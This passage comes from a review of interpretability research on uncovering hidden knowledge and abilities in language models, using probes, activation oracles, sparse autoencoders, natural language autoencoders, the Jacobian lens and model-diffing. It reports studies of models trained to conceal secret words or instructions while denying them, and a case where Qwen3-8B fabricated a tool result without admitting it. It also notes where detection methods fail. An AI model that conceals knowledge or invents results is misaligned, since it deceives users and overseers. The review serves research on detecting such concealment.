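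Bazzani and Mossing think this loss may happen because training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation. A description that copied the original text might do that very well but give an investigator no new information. Other scores, including one for finding a secret word, kept improving for most of the training. The best point to stop training therefore depends on what someone wants to find, and a developer can't rely on the training score to choose it. Letting the tool draw on activations from earlier in the text improved its score on the book's era, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

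In another experiment, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations at that point contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. Descriptions of honest transcripts met the same standard only about 1% of the time. Scores varied a lot between versions of the tool that produced the descriptions, so this is better evidence that descriptions can reveal such information than of how often they do.

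### Secrets that researchers planted

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Researchers give such models, called model organisms, a known secret, goal or flaw so that they can measure how well detection methods work. In the first of three settings, the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. In the second, one version of the model gives advice suited to a woman and another gives advice suited to a man, but both deny knowing the user's gender. In the third, the model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing what the instruction says.

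A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It tried to guess the secret from an exchange with the secret-keeping model and the results of one elicitation technique. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and allowed it one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. A technique counted as useful if the auditor guessed right more often with its results than from the exchange alone.

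White-box tools usually helped when the model was using its secret in an ordinary conversation. One of these tools turns activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely, and another is a sparse autoencoder. The tools gave little or no help when the researchers applied them to the original models, which had no secret. This is good evidence that the tools were detecting something the extra training had added.

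Cywiński and colleagues report that a black-box technique was the most effective in all three settings. It gets the model to continue a text that somebody else has begun, instead of answering a question. When the auditor had to work from direct questions about the secret, this technique let it find the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also improved on the exchange alone in these two settings, but by less. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

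The white-box tools did worse here partly because a model can refuse to discuss a secret word such as "gold" without representing it, so the activations during a refusal may contain no trace of the word. An inspector would do better to examine the activations while the model is giving hints.

An earlier draft of the study overstated how well white-box tools worked. The researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it and made the secret word unrealistically easy for the tools to find. For the later version, the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. The same problem could affect other tests that use model organisms, because a secret that researchers plant quickly may be easier to find than one that a model picks up during ordinary training.

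The auditor's task was also much easier than an open search. In the gender setting, it only had to choose between two genders. Cywiński and colleagues also note that a longer conversation might have uncovered the secrets without any special technique. Even so, their black-box technique did better than the white-box tools on models that had learned not to reveal their secrets, where inspecting a model's internals might seem most likely to help.

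### What "hidden" means, and whether the gap shrinks

Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden when a model's activations rank answers better than its output probabilities do. Villuri and colleagues could read a conclusion's validity from the output scores, so it was mostly not hidden by this definition, but it was hidden from anyone who saw only "YES". Bazzani and Mossing count whatever a model can't or won't report as hidden, while Cywiński and colleagues count information that a model uses but denies having. A larger model could therefore have less hidden knowledge by one definition and more by another.

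The gap narrows quickly in the test of logical conclusions. The ranking figures below are the share of pairs in which the valid conclusion scores higher than the invalid one.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct when limited to "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Ranking by output margin | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
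| Ranking by probe | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". The probe's advantage over the output margin shrank from about eight percentage points to one.

Other comparisons leave a larger gap. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that the accuracy of Qwen3's answers rose by about 23 percentage points between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, while a probe's accuracy rose by about 10. The larger model's answers were still 9.6% less accurate than the probe. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested knowledge of mythology in 18 models with public weights. The gap between probe and output shrank as models got larger in all five families that included more than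 one size, but it did not close in any of them. In the Llama 3 family it fell only from 0.70 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both studies compare probes with the answers that models give, so a better prompt or a different cut-off might remove some of the remaining gap.

A larger model also has more knowledge that it could fail to state. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts the model hadn't stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. The share that it had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40%. Size may be an even greater problem when a model conceals something on purpose. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that earlier methods for detecting lies and concealed knowledge stop working reliably as models grow, at least when a prompt tells the model to conceal what it knows.

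These studies used probes only on fairly small models, and Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without access to their activations. The studies therefore don't show how much access to a leading model's activations would add to good questioning. It would probably add little for the three attributes that Bazzani and Mossing tested. They say that a model as capable as Opus 4.8 would need a new test, built on things it can't reliably report.

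## How do tools report content that nobody specified in advance?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose a subject before they looked inside the model, such as the maker of a bus, the age of a blogger or a secret word. An investigator with no subject in mind needs a tool to help find one. Probes and activation oracles require a question, but sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens can produce a report on any activation without one. Researchers can also compare two versions of a model to see what changed.

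### Tools that need a question

A probe for French can't detect that a text is a contract, even if the activations clearly encode that fact. But probes take little compute to run, and their simple arithmetic leaves little room for them to produce findings that aren't in the activations.

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, each starting from a copy of the model it would examine. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a film review as positive. The researcher records some activations while the model reads the review, then writes a prompt for the oracle with a row of question marks followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark reserves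 a place for one activation. Early in the oracle's own computation, the researcher's software adds the recorded activation *v* to the oracle's activation *h* at that place:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × (*v* ÷ ‖*v*‖)

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 250, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. This lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

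Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle received activations from a conversation and answered questions about the instructions the model had been given beforehand, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) before or after the recorded activations. These last examples need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

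The researchers then tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. A single question to the oracle recovered the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. For the encoded instruction, the rates were 59% and 52%.

These scores need careful interpretation because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. A correct answer about a film review may therefore reveal nothing beyond what the review says. Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by training models on biographies of 100 invented people, then recording activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the three models with public weights named details such as the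 person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Oracles can therefore read some knowledge that is in a model's weights but not in the prompt, though not reliably.

An oracle can report anything that a sentence can express, and it needs no retraining for a new question. But somebody has to think of the question and choose the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

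### Why an unprompted report can carry more weight

An oracle can guess an answer from the wording of the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it might have answered yes because the question made this sound plausible. They also doubt they would have thought to ask.

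Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose an oracle is asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, and it answers yes 90% of the time when the model does and 45% of the time when it doesn't. A yes doubles the odds that the model does. A tool that receives no question might mention Russian in 20% of its descriptions when the model represents the user that way and in 0.5% when it doesn't, so a mention multiplies the odds by 40. This tool would miss the representation far more often than the oracle would, but a mention would be much stronger evidence than the oracle's yes.

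The advantage depends on how rarely the tool mentions something falsely, which researchers have to measure. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that one tool mentioned "book" when describing models with many different secret words. Its mention of "book" was therefore weak evidence that the secret was "book", even though nobody had suggested the word. Even a low rate of false mentions can mislead an investigator who reads many descriptions. If a tool falsely mentioned Russian in 0.5% of its descriptions, a thousand descriptions would contain about five false mentions, and an investigator who noticed one could easily mistake it for a real finding.

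Oracles are also sensitive to how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings could raise or lower scores by about 10%. They compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether it had answered "out of ethical concern". The second wording supplies an explanation that the oracle can repeat.

### Sparse autoencoders: choosing from a learned dictionary

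To build a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers record a very large number of activations, usually from one layer, and train a small network to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a dictionary. Every entry is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. The researchers choose how many entries there are, but training determines what each one is.

The first half of the network, the encoder, works out how strongly each entry is present. For entry number *i*, it multiplies the activation *h* by a list of weights *wᵢ*, adds a constant *bᵢ*, and replaces any negative result with zero:

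*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ·h* + *bᵢ*)

The second half, the decoder, multiplies each dictionary direction *dᵢ* by its strength and adds the results to get a rebuilt activation, *ĥ* = *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … (Many SAEs also add a constant list.) Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f₁* + *f₂* + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the strengths of the entries, multiplied by a weight λ that the researchers set. This penalty makes the result sparse, meaning that most strengths are zero. The researchers keep every direction at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by combining long directions with tiny strengths. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

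Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three entries: "recipes" (1, 0), "warnings" (0, 1) and "allergy warnings in recipes" (0.6, 0.8). Three units of "recipes" plus four of "warnings" rebuild the activation exactly, so with λ at 0.1 the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. But the encoder might instead give "allergy warnings in recipes" a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 4.9 and the other entries zero, which rebuilds the activation as (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is then 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.49, for a loss of 0.50. Training therefore favours the single entry, even though it is slightly less accurate.

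The example also shows what happens when the dictionary lacks an entry. Without one for allergy warnings, the SAE would report recipes and warnings separately, and a reader would have to connect them. If "recipes" were the only entry, the SAE would leave out the 4. The squared error would rise to at least 16, which would show that something was missing but not what.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, and its dictionary may have millions of entries, none of which comes with a name. To label an entry, researchers usually search a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what these passages have in common. The entry for allergy warnings might be labelled "nuts" if most of its passages happened to mention peanuts. Researchers therefore don't have to specify a concept before training, but a person or a model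 still has to recognise it afterwards. If the beehive network had an entry for its unnamed hum, the label might just be "recordings from colonies that died".

Dictionaries are most likely to leave out rare content, because an entry that is seldom useful does little to reduce the average loss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry especially about ideas that a model has pieced together from many documents, like the identity of City 50337. In their example, a model had learned a set of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and had also learned what linked them. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the link.

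Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, but running them takes little enough that they can be used on long texts. An investigator could search the labels of the active features for "deception" instead of reading them all, but that would again mean choosing the subject in advance.

### Natural language autoencoders: describing an activation in sentences

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by rebuilding activations, but it uses a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Bazzani and Mossing used it to recover the ages of bloggers and the eras of books.

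An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking it to explain an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which is a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only this description and produces a new activation. Training aims to make the new activation close to the original:

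*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description, and AR(*z*) is the activation reconstructor's output from *z*. E means the average over many activations and descriptions. Leaving something important out of a description should make the activation harder to rebuild, so training should push the verbaliser to include it.

A language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as input in place of a word, and untrained verbalisers write nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, using examples. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and recorded the model's activation at each cut. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. One text about Korean history broke off partway through "Joseon", the name of a dynasty. Opus listed the unfinished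 name, the formal style of a historical chronicle and the cabinet meeting that the text was about to describe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus had access only to the texts, so its summaries were guesses about what the model represents. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser starts out describing the sorts of things Opus listed, in much the same style, and the style persists through later training.

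The main stage uses reinforcement learning, without example summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. If the reconstructions' squared errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the first and less likely to write ones like the last. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions. An extra penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its earlier way of writing.

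Researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − *L* ÷ E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. An FVE of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than this guess, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9), the squared errors are 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 and 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Their average, *L*, is 0.125, so the FVE is 1 − 0.125 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75.

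In the real system, the FVE was about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. It rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A final score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Because the score is an average, a description could omit a small but important part of an activation without lowering the score much.

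The loss doesn't require descriptions to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the warm start did produce garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser could also copy out the original text, and it does sometimes quote from it, but it can't copy everything because it writes fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

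An NLA isn't limited to a dictionary of features, so it can express relationships that an SAE would split into separate features. For example, it could describe "a recipe that warns people with nut allergies" even if no single feature covered that idea. But its output is harder to trust because the verbaliser can add its own conclusions, and NLA descriptions do contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbaliser has less material for extra conclusions when it receives one activation instead of the whole text, though they call this speculation. They also suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour planted in it.

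Each NLA reads one layer. In the test with the odd habits, an NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the link between them. NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the link. An investigator who didn't know about the link would have no particular reason to try the earlier layer.

The computation required also limits how much anyone can inspect. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 high-end graphics processors a day and a half. The finished verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, so investigators have to choose where to look. The choice matters because descriptions can omit relevant content even at nearby tokens. In one experiment,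 the model openly said it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions for tokens next to that statement did not mention the suspicion.

Descriptions are easier to read than lists of numbered features, and another language model can search or summarise them. But the person or model reading them still has to notice that a mention of "Russian" is odd in an English conversation.

### The Jacobian lens: words a model is ready to say

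Cywiński and colleagues used the logit lens, a simple tool that turns an activation from a middle layer into a list of likely words. A language model's last step converts its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier activation. It works fairly well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently.

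*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the paper to general readers. The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. If raising one number in a middle-layer activation by 0.01 raises a number in the final activation by 0.02, the matching entry in the table is 2.

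The researchers calculated these tables for a thousand prompts. They measured how the activation at each position *t* affects the final activation at the same position and every later one, *t*′, and averaged the results for each layer *ℓ*:

*J_ℓ* = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ ÷ ∂*h*_*ℓ*,*t*]

Averaging removes most of the effects specific to a single prompt and leaves what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by *J_ℓ* and apply the model's usual last step, which produces a ranked list of the whole vocabulary. They don't have to train another model or choose a concept to look for.

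In one demonstration, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on working out 3² − 2. They read the activations at "ook" in "crookedly". In earlier layers, the top words included "arithmetic" and "math". In later layers, they included "nine", which is 3², and then "seven", the answer. In the last few layers, the top words switched to "edly", the next fragment the model had to write. None of the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence.

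The researchers knew which numbers to expect, but the lens ranks every token the same way regardless. They also repeated the test with other expressions and by asking the model to think about things such as citrus fruits. The target almost never reached the top of the list when the prompt didn't ask the model to think of it, so the appearance of "seven" is good evidence that the lens was picking up the sum.

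The words on the list can also represent concepts the model uses to reach its answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps led Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

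The lens can show a concept as a single item only if the concept has its own token. "Prompt injection", the practice of hiding instructions to a model in text it reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put them together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next token. Even in the layers between, the researchers couldn't make sense of some lists.

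The lens often misses information that a model uses automatically, which is a more serious problem for finding content nobody asked about. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty places in the prompt. Similarly, a model supplied an adjective where a sentence required one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only if the researchers had first asked what part of speech came next.

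In both experiments, the model already had the information, but asking the question brought it to where the lens could display it. The lens might therefore miss that the insurer's model distinguishes customers' letters from relatives' letters, if the model uses the distinction only to predict the next word. The lens is better suited to finding information that a model is actively working with but that doesn't appear in its output.

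The directions that the lens reads never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, although they had a large effect on what the model could report. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, so it could in principle miss everything in those directions.

Each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, so developers could run the lens on large numbers of transcripts and flag some for review. They would still need a rule for what to flag. A list of alarming words would catch only what its authors had thought of, and the lens's full word lists would soon be too many for a person to read.

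### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often train an existing model further, to give it a new skill or style. They may want to know what else the training changed. To find out, researchers can give the same text to both versions, record the activation at the same position *p* in each, and subtract:

Δ*ₚ*(*x*) = *hₚ*(*x*; new) − *hₚ*(*x*; original)

Here *x* is the text. Anything the two versions represent identically cancels out, so an investigator doesn't have to sort through everything the model knows. But the difference is still a list of numbers, so the researchers need another tool to put it into words.

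Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to an activation oracle and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The new versions of the models had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The text was harmless, so any mention of risky investments had to come from the difference. Although the oracle had never trained on differences, its answers often gave another language model enough information to identify the subject of the extra training.

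Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried the same thing with NLAs in October 2026. They first had to check that a verbaliser trained on whole activations could describe the result of adding and subtracting them. They used word analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman", which should give "queen". When the activations were recorded at the words themselves, 80–87% of descriptions named the expected answer. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

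They then turned to models that each concealed one of 20 secret words, and described how these differed from the originals. The prompts were unrelated to the secrets, but for most of the models the secret word appeared in at least some descriptions. For all four original models the researchers started from, it appeared most often at positions before the user's message, in the standing instructions or the markers around them. Activations there can't depend on what the user asks, because a language model processes text from left to right. For these models, an investigator therefore wouldn't have needed to find the right prompt or have the model generate any text.

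This is encouraging for searching without a specific question in mind, though planted secrets like these may be unusually easy to find. Position also mattered a lot, since a secret word could show up in nearly every reading at one marker and in none at the next.

An NLA trained on the original model usually worked on lightly modified versions, but not on one that had been further trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, much of it computer code. Comparing two versions of a model also cannot reveal anything they share. If the museum's model could already identify a clock's maker before it learned to correct punctuation, comparing the versions from before and after that training would not reveal this ability.

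The researchers also tried to make the tool better at reading differences by continuing its training with a bonus for naming the right secret word. They then tested it on models with other secrets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. But the descriptions became less likely to contain words such as "hint" or "secret", which suggest that the model is hiding something, so the bonus seems to have made the tool worse at detecting concealment. A developer who wants to find unexpected changes can't easily design such a bonus, because it has to reward something known.

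Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared several tools on models trained on bad advice. A language-model agent received each tool's output and wrote a hypothesis about what the training had changed. An agent without any tool could instead send up to five prompts to the original and the modified model. The Activation Difference Lens in the table is an earlier method that turns the difference into likely words and also uses it to steer the model's writing in that direction. Scores run from 1 to 5. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the training, and higher scores require it to notice that something is wrong with the model.

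| Extra training | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All the white-box tools did better than prompting, although prompting was limited to five prompts and all the results come from one small model. The NLA did worst of the three on average, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues read its descriptions to find out why. Most began with a remark about genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", a habit left over from training. Only some mentioned the subject of the bad advice, and then only in passing. The agent mistook the constant remarks about style for the main finding and usually left the bad advice out of its conclusion. Comparing the descriptions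 with ones from a harmlessly modified model might have shown the agent that the remarks about style were uninformative.

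## Can inspection reveal an ability a model has never shown?

A feature for checkmate would help a language model predict chess commentary, perhaps by making the word "mate" more likely at the right point in a match report. Finding a checkmate in three moves is much harder, because the model has to work through several possible moves and the replies to each. An inspector who found the feature would know that the model represents the concept, but would learn very little about how well it plays.

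Failing to find a concept in a model is also weak evidence that the model lacks the related ability. The small network that learned modular addition had nothing resembling a carry, so an inspector who looked only for carries might have concluded that it couldn't add.

The best evidence for an ability is the model doing the task. If it fails when asked, researchers can reword the prompt, train the model briefly on the task, or change its activations while it works. But they must check that their help didn't supply the ability. A prompt with worked examples may reveal the method, training may teach the model something it couldn't do before, and changing activations can supply part of the answer. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, it answered 6. This shows that the model can work out how many legs an ant has, but not that it can recognise an ant from a description,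 because the researchers had supplied the ant.

One safeguard is to test the model on many new cases. Another is to give the same help to a similar model that lacks the ability. That model should still fail. Studies of models trained to hide an ability suggest that light training on correct examples usually brings it back, though the same training can also improve models with no hidden ability.

### Interventions that work before ordinary prompts

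For this comparison, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used the same network earlier in its training. They trained small image generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. The prompt was a short list of numbers giving the colour and size, so a network could draw a small blue circle only by combining two properties that had never appeared together in its training pictures.

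The researchers saved copies of each of the five networks during training and tried three ways of making them draw a small blue circle. With ordinary prompts, some networks succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The second method added or subtracted the internal directions for concepts such as "blue" while the network was drawing. The third exaggerated the prompt, for example by changing the amounts of red, green and blue from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both the second and third methods worked on all five networks from about 6,000 steps.

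No intervention worked on copies of the networks from before that point. This is the best reason to think that the networks had acquired an ability, because an intervention that did the drawing by itself should have worked on those copies too. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished network that processes the prompt and transplanted it into earlier copies. When the finished network could respond to ordinary prompts, the earlier copies with the transplanted part could too, again from about the same point in training. Later training therefore seems mainly to have taught the networks to connect the prompt to something they could already do.

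A test with photographs of faces gave a more extreme result. The researchers held back pictures of women wearing hats from the training data, and the network never learned to produce them from ordinary prompts in 2 million training steps. Interventions on its activations did produce such pictures, and their success rate rose after about 500,000 steps.

These experiments show that small image models can have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. They are much weaker evidence that inspection can reveal such abilities. The exaggerated prompt changed only the input, yet it worked as early in training as the internal intervention did. The researchers also knew which picture they wanted and which concepts it combined. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general have hidden abilities, and they mention those that chain-of-thought prompting brought out in language models,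 but there too a better prompt was enough.

### Internal changes that come before better test scores

A network can also be partway through acquiring an ability while its test scores are still poor. In "grokking", a network memorises its training examples long before it suddenly starts doing well on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer network that adds two numbers and wraps round at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

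The researchers took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotation. It converts a number *a* into the angle 2π*ka* ÷ 113, where *k* is a whole number. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and a full turn brings the total back to the start, just as 113 wraps round to 0. For two numbers *a* and *b*, the network then scores each possible answer *c* using

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

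This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, an answer that is wrong by one would still score 0.998, so the network adds up waves for five different values of *k*, which peak together only at the right answer.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could examine earlier copies of the network in two ways. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five waves (and a constant) in the network's output and measured the error. A low value means the rotation method gives good answers by itself. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the five waves and measured the error on the training examples. A high value means the network relies on rotation even for pairs it could have memorised.

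During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the rotation method. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall during this period, although the ordinary losses on training and test pairs stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only afterwards, while the network was losing what it had memorised. Training penalised large weights, and the rotation method could solve the task with smaller ones.

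This is strong evidence that an ability can develop unseen, because the researchers understood the mechanism well enough to remove it, and performance collapsed when they did. But their measures required knowing which five waves the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically get such measures by analysing a finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier copies of the network. A developer halfway through training would have no finished mechanism to analyse. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they can't predict when the jump will come.

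There may not always be a gradual build-up to measure. Park and colleagues contrast their results with grokking, because their model's ability to draw small blue circles appeared suddenly even when they intervened on the activations.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for similar patterns in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights and publicly available copies from throughout its training. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for a given input. The researchers recorded which experts the model used for thousands of training texts, at ten points in training.

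Li and colleagues found that after the model's loss on a text had settled, its routes through its experts kept changing. Routes for different texts became more alike, and the experts chosen in neighbouring layers became more consistent. Scores on related questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects rose only some time after the loss had settled. They report that the two routing measures correlated strongly with these scores.

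These measures are much closer to what an open search needs than the five waves, because they require neither test questions nor an understanding of the mechanism. But they are much less specific. A change in the routes for mathematical texts might suggest that the model is getting better at mathematics, without showing which problems it can newly solve. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Li and colleagues gave each copy extra training before testing it, so it's unclear how much of the pattern comes from the original training alone.

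Muckatira and colleagues avoided this problem, but with far smaller models, of 35 to 130 million weights. They tested five points of English grammar by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an almost identical incorrect one. The models reached 80% accuracy first on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and later on the rest. Correct and incorrect sentences differed more clearly in the models' activations after this improvement than before it. This shows that internal changes accompany a new ability, which is less useful than advance warning of one. Unlike Park and colleagues, neither study tried to bring out an ability early by changing activations.

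### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

An inspector might also find an ability by observing the model use it. For example, the Jacobian lens showed Sonnet 4.5 working out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether NLAs could reveal longer reasoning of this kind. They had three models answer about 900 competition problems for school pupils immediately, without writing out any steps. They then read the NLA's description of the last activation before each answer, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

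One description came close to what the researchers were looking for. The problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description of Gemma 3 27B's activation included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the correct answer, 2. It also included an incorrect value, 1.5.

Most descriptions were less informative. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B each got 45 right and 78 wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, did much worse.

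| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, perhaps among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A recognisable line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

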